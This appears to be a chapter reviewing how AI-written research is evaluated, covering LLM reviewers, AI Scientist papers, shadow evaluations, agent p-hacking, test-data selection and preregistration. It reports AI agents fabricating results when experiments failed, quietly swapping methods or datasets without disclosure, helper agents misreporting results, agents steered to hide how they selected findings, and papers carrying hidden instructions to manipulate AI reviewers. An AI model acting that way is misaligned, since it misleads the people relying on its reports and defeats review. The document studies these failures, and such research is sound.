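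Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also included more work than anyone could finish in three months. One called for recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's outputs, and a reviewer had singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer counted this against the paper. Six AI ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, but the result holds when those six are excluded.

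Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that reviewers first found most exciting even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. A laboratory that used such ratings to screen proposals before running experiments would have gained little. The sample is small, the model is old, and prompting is a narrow field, so the size of the drop may not be the same in other research.

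### Language models as reviewers

Expert panels are slow, and Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of an idea. Language models are far cheaper, but they did worse than people at judging the same ideas. The best of five set-ups matched the experts' ranking 53% of the time, and the reviewer from The AI Scientist matched it 43% of the time.

A finished paper gives a reviewer more to assess. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the first version of that system, reported that its automated reviewer made the right decision on about 70% of 500 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, compared with 0.14 between the scores of two individual human reviewers. This comparison favors the automated reviewer, because an average of several reviewers' scores contains less noise than one reviewer's score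 and is therefore easier to correlate with.

The later version matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy but was more lenient. Lu and colleagues report that it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. For human reviewers, the figures were 17% and 52%. Leniency is riskier than strictness when agents can write hundreds of papers, because it lets through far more bad ones.

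Conferences have begun using such reviews anyway. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, generated one for every submission at less than $1 per paper, using credits that OpenAI donated. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses and reports that participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Survey opinions are weaker evidence than a check of each criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists checked the criticisms in reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported.

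The same study found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people, so an extra AI reviewer adds less than an extra person. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that language models focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do. AI reviewers may therefore be least useful for judging novelty, which has no test other than review.

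### What an acceptance shows

The first version of The AI Scientist started from code templates that people had written for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that writes its own starting code and explores many versions of an experiment in parallel. The team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that invited negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance.

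The system wrote the paper without human editing, but people picked three ideas from about forty, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so. The acceptance shows that it could, but is weak evidence of anything more, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance, at least one would be accepted about two times in three.

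The accepted paper also had a serious flaw. It concluded that a certain training penalty does not help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. When the team read the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which undermines a test of new combinations. The workshop reviewers had mainly asked for a clearer rationale, other network types and more varied tasks.

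Reviewers also accept flawed papers written by humans. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances.

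Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, tested AI systems as reviewers as well as authors. AI systems had to be the first authors, and three language models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6, and the organisers accepted 48. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three models applied very different standards despite having the same instructions. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it included only the positive results.

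Some of the most useful checks didn't judge quality. An automated search for every cited work flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of submissions. Another scan found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues also found that authors described 23.3% of submissions, but only 14.9% of accepted papers, as almost entirely AI work at every stage.

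*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the failures behind one accepted paper. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents, narrowed the ideas it generated to four, and tried to turn each into a paper. Three attempts failed. In one, the plan called for a new way of searching through possible future actions, but training hit a computing limit after 1% of its steps. The coding agent then switched to a simpler standard method, which it described as "vastly more efficient", so the new code no longer tested the original idea.

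The fourth project needed only repeated sampling of a model's answers, not model training. It tested whether inconsistent answers reveal a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The method failed because well-trained models refuse in uniform wording, as the paper explained. The three AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4 out of 6, and the human gave it 4. The reviewer that gave the 6 found no significant weaknesses, while the other three criticised the paper's narrow scope. People had chosen the ideas and toned down overconfident claims in the draft. The conference record shows one success, and readers know of the other three attempts only because Trehan and Chopra chose to report them.

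### Good proposals, invented results

A single project can combine novel ideas with unreliable results. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from conference workshops and had two LLM judges score each stage of the work. Ideas from six models received average overall scores between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10. But when the coding agent Claude Code ran experiments, it produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The agent repeatedly made up results when an experiment failed to run.

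The 80% figure is rough because it comes from a 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, in which the coding agent worked on only ten of the tasks. The contrast between stages is more informative. Papers written from these experiments scored between 7.3 and 8.1 for clarity but only between 5.1 and 6.1 for soundness. The judges noticed that something was wrong, but a soundness score of 6 is lenient for a paper whose data may not exist. Judges can establish fabrication only by comparing the paper with the logs.

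### Grading by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who could not be fooled by a fluent paper. In July 2026 they published two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem. One question was how a language model's personality traits are arranged in its weights and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from its training data.

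Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate funds for computing. They did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. The graders rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The personality paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality, but its grader thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

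The agents were honest. Seven of eleven collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking, but Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. But on the question about tables, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small experiments on artificially altered data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Six weak tests don't support that conclusion, even if they are reported accurately.

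The study also shows how much a verdict depends on the choice of LLM reviewer. The agents' own review tool did not accept a draft in about fifteen rounds. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance all four times, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. A developer who quoted only that tool could have reported two successes. The stricter tool was right about these papers, but none of them was good, so the results don't show whether it would accept a good one.

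Critics can object that the evaluation used only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues count five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting.

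These objections cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the rejections. Anyone can check that six failed attempts don't prove a detector impossible and that both papers broke the conference's page limit. More time might not have helped, as both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. The design lacks a control in which human researchers new to the question write a paper and the same people grade it without knowing who wrote it. Without one, it is hard to say how harshly these graders would treat any outsider's answer.

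### The society of 936 agents

The experiment with 936 agents provides numbers that two case studies cannot. It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. According to Maier, the human operators provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the agents' experiments used small language models with public weights, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

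Agents adopted some good habits without being required to. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing the study. Agents reported that their main hypothesis had held up in only 22.6% of all studies. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Agents also recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every one they tested.

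A number can match the output when recomputed even if the experiment behind it is unsound. One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in total. When a guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' labels were therefore at best a rough guide to which criticisms would overturn a conclusion, and the editor had to run the code to find out.

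Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their scores therefore give authors little reason to disclose limitations.

Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, with the authors' names removed. On a 10-point scale, the agent studies scored 0.39 points lower for novelty, but about 2 points higher for rigour and for claims that fit the evidence. These scores call for caution because the two models read only text, and all 21 text-only judge set-ups tested in the project failed a simple check using scrambled words. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a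 structured process for replication.

A second comparison found a much larger gap. Of 166 human papers on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills), 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. This overstates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour novelty, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. The preprints in the first comparison are a fairer comparison group, but the judges there were less trustworthy. Human work came out as more novel in both comparisons.

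Scoring can narrow the range of ideas that agents try. In controlled trials within the project, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early top-scoring idea instead of exploring others.

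## How choosing among analyses produces false discoveries

A reviewer sees the analysis that the author chose to report, but usually not the ones the author tried and dropped. Agent B's hundred training recipes showed how trying many options can produce a benchmark gain by luck. In most empirical sciences, a researcher can also try many analyses of a single dataset by changing which people to include, which outcome to measure or which other factors to control for. Each change creates another chance that an effect that doesn't exist will look statistically significant.

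### How the error rate grows

Suppose an agent tests for effects that don't exist. A single test at threshold $a$ gives a false positive with probability $a$ and avoids one with probability $1-a$. If the agent runs $k$ independent tests, it avoids a false positive in all of them with probability $(1-a)^k$. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

$$
1-(1-a)^k.
$$

If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. With fourteen or more tests, a false positive is more likely than not.

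Analyses of the same data are rarely independent. If an agent runs a test with and without the oldest participants, the two versions share most of their data, so they tend to be wrong together and the second adds little to the risk of a false positive. The table shows how correlation affects this risk for ten two-sided tests at the 5% threshold, assuming normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair of tests.

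| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% |

Correlation between analyses reduces how much each extra one adds to the risk of a false discovery, but the number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions about how to handle the data allow 1,024 combinations.

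### How many significant findings are true

The false-positive rate alone doesn't tell a reader how likely a significant finding is to be true. That also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, gave a formula for this in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). If $R$ is the number of true hypotheses for every false one, and $w$ is the power of the test, then

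$$
\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{wR}{wR+a}.
$$

Suppose 100 hypotheses are true and 1,000 are false, so $R$ is 1 to 10. Testing each one once with 80% power will detect 80 of the true effects. At a 5% threshold, it will also produce 50 false positives. About 62% of the 130 positive findings are then true.

Now suppose researchers try each hypothesis ten times, independently, and report a finding if any try succeeds. The formula becomes

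$$
\frac{R\,[1-(1-w)^k]}{R\,[1-(1-w)^k]+1-(1-a)^k}.
$$

With ten tries, almost all of the 100 true effects will produce at least one success, but so will about 401 of the 1,000 false ones, so the share of findings that are true falls to about 20%. Ioannidis derived this version for separate teams working on the same question, but it applies equally to one agent that tries ten times. If the tries have a correlation of 0.5, the share is still at most 26%.

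The share of findings that are true depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, 94% of findings from single tests would be true, and 71% of those from ten tries. An agent that can generate and test hypotheses for a few dollars will probably try more unlikely ones than a person would, which lowers the share that are true before any selection begins.

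### Human researchers and their choices

*False-Positive Psychology* (2011), by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, measured how some ordinary research choices affect the false-positive rate. It used simulated experiments with no real effect. Choosing between two related outcomes, or averaging them, raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding participants when the first result wasn't significant raised it to 7.7%. Combining these with flexibility about control variables and which experimental conditions to report raised it to 61%.

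They also ran a real experiment, in which students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. The statistics they reported were accurate, but by choosing what to report, they obtained a significant result for the impossible conclusion that hearing the Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger.

Choosing among analyses can produce a false discovery even when the researcher runs only one test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent studying how a minimum wage affects employment. The agent looks at the data for teenagers and adults, then tests whichever group seems to respond more. If neither group responds and their errors are independent, the test will come out significant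 about 10% of the time, because the agent has in effect picked the stronger of two results. A 5% threshold limits false positives to 5% only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

Many-analyst studies show how much results can vary with the choice of analysis. In the best-known one, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant bias in either direction, so the teams disagreed less than the 20 to 9 split suggests. Because no team had a reason to prefer one answer, the study measures the range of results a motivated researcher could have picked from, not how often researchers p-hack.

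In another study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later analysis by George Borjas and Nate Breznau found that teams opposed to immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support, while teams in favour of it tended to conclude the opposite. In the referee study, however, analysts' prior beliefs had little to do with their results. The evidence that beliefs influence human analysts' results is therefore mixed, but there is strong evidence that analysts can get different results by choosing different methods.

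### Agents looking for a finding

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". Each agent reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The problem persists in recent models, with rates of 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

A false positive rate of 54% is equivalent to running 15 independent tests and reporting any success. A rate of 98% is equivalent to running about 76. If agents with these rates tested hypotheses with prior odds of 1 to 10 and never missed a real effect, about 16% of the first agent's positive findings would be true, and about 9% of the second's. Since 9% of the hypotheses were true at the start, a reader would learn almost nothing from a significant result by the second agent.

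The request for a compelling finding probably raised these rates. An agent could have answered that the data held none, but many users would see that as a failure to do the task. This kind of pressure is common, but the rates may be lower when a user asks a neutral question.

Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had run. This did not restore the stated error rate, because the agents had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant as when it was not. An agent's report that it limited its search is therefore poor evidence that its results did not influence its choice of analysis.

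### What it takes to steer an agent

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the many-analyst design with AI agents in 4,946 runs. They used three datasets: the soccer data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each run began with a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, but the agent chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit.

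The runs used four language models and five personas, which are instructions that give the agent a role or attitude. One persona was neutral, one had the agent regard the hypothesis as implausible, and one had it be convinced of the hypothesis. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for supporting results and present the most favourable defensible one. The fifth repeated those instructions and added that the agent should not mention this in its report, and that the user did not care how it reached the goal.

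An LLM auditor read the trace of every run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs with the first three personas, but 53% and 57% with the two that sought support. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the most insistent persona than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

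Most of the shift came from the instruction to search. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Revealing a hunch did not by itself corrupt the analysis, which should reassure honest users. Journals have more reason to worry, because a dishonest author can give the instruction in private, and the auditor missed many of the results. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, so newer ones may be harder to steer.

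Samuel Asher and colleagues tested this more directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, using 640 sessions with Claude and Codex. Summarising this study and a similar one, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, but standard prompts, or prompts that merely pointed in a direction, shifted the results only modestly.

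### Changing the verdict without changing the estimates

An agent can support a hypothesis by changing its statistics or by describing the same numbers more favourably. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by recording both the agents' estimates and the verdicts they drew from them. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each completed 20 runs on the immigration question under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one gave the agent anti-immigration views, and one told it to try several defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

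| Runs out of 20 that declared support | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Anti-immigration views | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The third prompt raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of its models that gave a significant negative effect rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's verdicts and estimates both changed little. A grader who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect on Claude Code.

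Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the third prompt, only 8 did, and Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule.

Their own counts suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. With a written rule, the agent declared support in none of the 11 neutral runs but in at least 6 of the 8 runs under the third prompt, which requested that verdict. In a few of these, it loosened the rule or the threshold, and in one it counted a p-value of 10% as support. To prevent this, a grader would have to check that the rule was strict enough and that the agent had followed it.

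Claude Code also had more analyses to choose from. Under the neutral prompt, it averaged about 53 models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams and 18 for Codex. Every one of its runs included more models than planned.

Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone can also shift the estimates. They gave Claude Code agents, running Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating one of two opposing views on a research question, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions concerned immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted 100 models, in ten rounds of ten, and then picked one to report.

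On all four questions, the agents' reported results leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On the immigration question, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the agents still disagreed in the expected direction. This gap was about two fifths as large as on the real data, and it can only have come from the agents' choices.

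Miao and colleagues' findings differ from those of Alizadeh and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one model the agent picked, where selection has its full effect. That can't explain the whole disagreement, because the camps in Miao and colleagues' study diverged before the final choice. Their results were almost identical in the first round and grew apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. Ten compulsory rounds of searching may have given the agents' beliefs more opportunity to affect the results, and the two studies also used different models.

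### Sound analyses and unsound selection

These results are a problem for method scores as well as for outcome scores. Another AI system checked the 160 reports in the study of opposing beliefs for major errors and passed 86% of them. Each report in a sample of 40 went to three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields, and 78% passed by majority vote. Reports from both camps passed at similar rates. A rubric that gave points for suitable models, sensible controls and reproducible code would have rewarded reports that contradicted each other.

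The human reviewers often disagreed, so a pass from two of three is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound. They also read only a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and might have rejected more reports if they had seen more information. But even a perfect analysis can mislead if the agent chose it from several because of its result. A reviewer who sees only that analysis can't detect how it was chosen.

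Even the trace may not reveal bias. In one run, an agent with anti-immigration views found a small negative association and took it as evidence for its position. An agent with the opposite views got an almost identical result, but objected that differences between countries could have distorted it and changed the model. The objection was reasonable, and a grader reading that trace would see a careful analyst. To detect the bias, the grader would need to know whether the agent would have raised the same objection to a result it liked.

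An evaluator can run an agent repeatedly on the same data to see what other analyses it might have chosen, which is impractical with people. Gunsilius and colleagues use repeated runs to correct an agent's p-value for its selection among analyses. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents try many analyses and recording them all. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had results in the most extreme 5% for reasonable analyses, nearly three times the share expected if the researchers had picked reasonable analyses at random.

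A low m-value doesn't prove that a finding is wrong, because the unusual analysis may be the best one. The measure also relies on agents exploring the same range of analyses as good researchers would. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' models with 342 models from human teams and found no agent model that matched a human one on all 174 recorded decisions. An analysis that looks extreme among those run by agents might be ordinary among experts.

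These analyses took about 15 minutes and $1.68 each in the study of opposing beliefs, so researchers can also afford to run many and disclose them all. Bertran and colleagues suggest reporting the whole distribution of results from many agents, along with the prompts. They also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result because the clear instructions left them little freedom.

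### Four pitfalls in two research systems

In the studies of steering, somebody asked the agent to look for support or gave it a belief, but selection can also be part of a system's design. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this kind of selection, using a task they had invented so that the models could not recall published answers. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled by whether it satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to design and test a machine-learning method that predicts the label.

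One possible pitfall was choosing easy benchmarks. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets and could judge their difficulty only from the best earlier scores. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easier datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores and 18% when it could not.

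To check whether test data leaked into training, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 used the test data in training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, because it had replaced the supplied data with smaller or artificial datasets. Agent Laboratory sometimes replaced the data too, and papers from both systems sometimes didn't disclose the substitution.

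The third pitfall was reporting only whichever of two equally valid measures looked better. Luo and colleagues added errors that lowered one measure more than the other, and found no evidence that either system chose the measure with the better result. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other looked better. This is careless, but it doesn't systematically favour good results.

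The fourth pitfall was selecting experiments by their test results, as both systems' internal rewards did. To measure how strongly test results affected selection, Luo and colleagues used each reward to select from five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, which developers may properly use for selection. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment got the worst test score. If a reward did not depend on test data, its selections would not have changed.

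Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and in 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%, and the share of trials in which it chose the worst experiment rose from zero to 49%. A reward that depends on the test scores is enough to produce such selection, even without any intention to cheat.

How much this exaggerates a result depends on the number of test items. If five equally good methods score around 80%, picking the highest test score adds about half a point on average with 10,000 items and nearly five points with 100. The reversal was also an artificial case, since validation and test scores would rarely conflict so strongly naturally. It shows that the reward used the test scores, but not how large the resulting errors are in real papers.

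Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM auditor could spot the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and compared an auditor that read only the paper with one that also had the logs and code.

| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
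| Misusing measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers alone. The logs helped because they listed experiments omitted from the papers. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with any paper produced by an AI system.

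The auditor was an early Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and a current model would probably do better. The researchers also inserted some pitfalls by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Even with the logs, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a pitfall, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. An auditor like this could help an editor decide which projects to examine first, but it would be too unreliable to reject papers by itself.

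## Preregistration: fixing the analysis before seeing the result

Preregistration tries to prevent selection, which an auditor searching an agent's logs for dropped analyses can only find after it has happened. If researchers commit to one analysis before they see any results, they can't choose it for its result, and a 5% threshold again limits false positives to 5%.

### How the two procedures work

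To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding data, statistical test, and the result that would count as support for the hypothesis. They post this plan to a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which records the date. They then collect the data, run the planned analysis, and report the result, whatever it is. They can still change the plan or explore the data in other ways, as long as the paper says so.

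In a registered report, researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect data, and reviewers can ask for a better design. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers carry out the study as agreed. This promise is meant to reduce publication bias, the habit of choosing papers for their results. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, blame this habit for a distorted literature with many false positives.

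| Error | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an analysis for its result | Blocks it if the plan is specific and the authors follow it | Blocks it in the same way, and reviewers check |
| Presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as a prediction | Exposes it to readers who open the plan | Exposes it to the reviewers |
| Journals turning down null results | No protection | Blocks it |
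| A weak design | No protection | Reviewers can object before the study starts |
| Running the analysis first and registering it afterwards | Blocks it only if the data do not exist yet | Blocks it only if the data do not exist yet |

How well preregistration works depends largely on how specific the plan is. A plan to test whether a drug "helps the heart" would still let researchers choose among blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths as the outcome after seeing the results for all three.

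### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

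In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, roughly half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. Among the earlier papers, 23% had not specified a main outcome.

Still, trials weren't randomly assigned to be registered, and every trial after 2000 was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim that registration caused the decline. They did check whether later trials more often compared a drug with another effective drug, and found that the share using a placebo had hardly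 changed.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop. About half of the earlier trials measured a sign such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to improve than survival, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The result for the first hypothesis in each paper was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Here too, researchers chose the format themselves, and they often use registered reports to retest findings they doubt. That would lower the share of positive results without any change in honesty.

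The 96% is suspicious even without a comparison group. Even if every hypothesis in those ordinary papers were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% of the results would be positive. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022) argues that such a record means either all the theories are correct or the literature is biased, and that the evidence points to bias.

There is weaker evidence that preregistration lowers the share of positive results when no journal has promised to publish the study. Another comparison matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on similar topics. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. The comparison is rough because the coders counted only planned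 tests in the preregistered studies but nearly every reported test in the unregistered ones. It still suggests that much of the difference Scheel and colleagues found may come from the journal's promise to publish, or from the kind of study people submit as a registered report.

### Plans that authors did not follow

A plan also does little if the authors depart from it and nobody checks. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had no deviations. One study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A deviation can be sensible, for instance when recruitment falls short, but readers who see only the paper will assume the authors followed their plan.

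The best-known failure concerns a paper that praised preregistration, large samples and open methods. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings from four laboratories had succeeded. The laboratories had used all three practices, and the paper said the high rate "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods".

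*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a blog post by Jessica (2024), describes an investigation that lasted more than seven months and began with a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper claimed to be preregistered, but the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title were not, and the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

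The retraction removes a piece of evidence for preregistration but doesn't show that preregistration fails. Even without its flaws, the study would have been weak evidence, because it compared its replication rate with those of earlier projects that differed in many other ways. The practical lesson for anyone grading research is to compare the registered plan with the paper, because a paper's statement that a plan exists proves very little.

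### A plan does not improve the idea

Aba Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration does not improve a weak theory or a weak test. The vague theory that social media "affects" mood fits almost any result, so a researcher can register a test of it, follow the plan exactly and learn very little. The same objection applies to agents. If the agent that concluded from six small experiments that no drift detector could exist had registered all six beforehand, its conclusion would have been just as poorly supported.

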